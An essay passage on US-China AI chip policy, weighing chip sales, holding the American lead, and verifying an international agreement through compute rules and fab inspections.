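Selling chips to China still has a drawback. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Great Game*, model two powers that trade with each other while competing for influence over other countries. American chips help Chinese companies build AI products, which give other countries an alternative if the United States cuts them off. In the model, a power gains more from holding its rival back when the two sell similar products, and does better to trade when their products serve different purposes.

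People who want to hold the lead have to assume it will last through the most important decisions about AI. Huawei's small output of AI chips supports that assumption for now. They also have to assume American companies will use the time to make AI safer and can keep their models from being stolen.

People who want to trade the lead for an agreement have to assume that China would sign and comply, that the United States would accept the same limits, and that inspectors could catch cheating. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious work. If that work started now, it would finish at the end of 2031, around the earliest date when China might have its own EUV machines in volume. Waiting for perfect verification could therefore use up much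 of the lead's bargaining value. Fab inspections could begin sooner and would be a sensible first request.

Reaching a political agreement may be harder than carrying out inspections. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to halt AI development. Baker and colleagues suggest that a serious accident or attack could change that quickly, pointing to the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the INF Treaty possible, so trial inspections at a few willing fabs would be useful even before the two governments were ready to negotiate.
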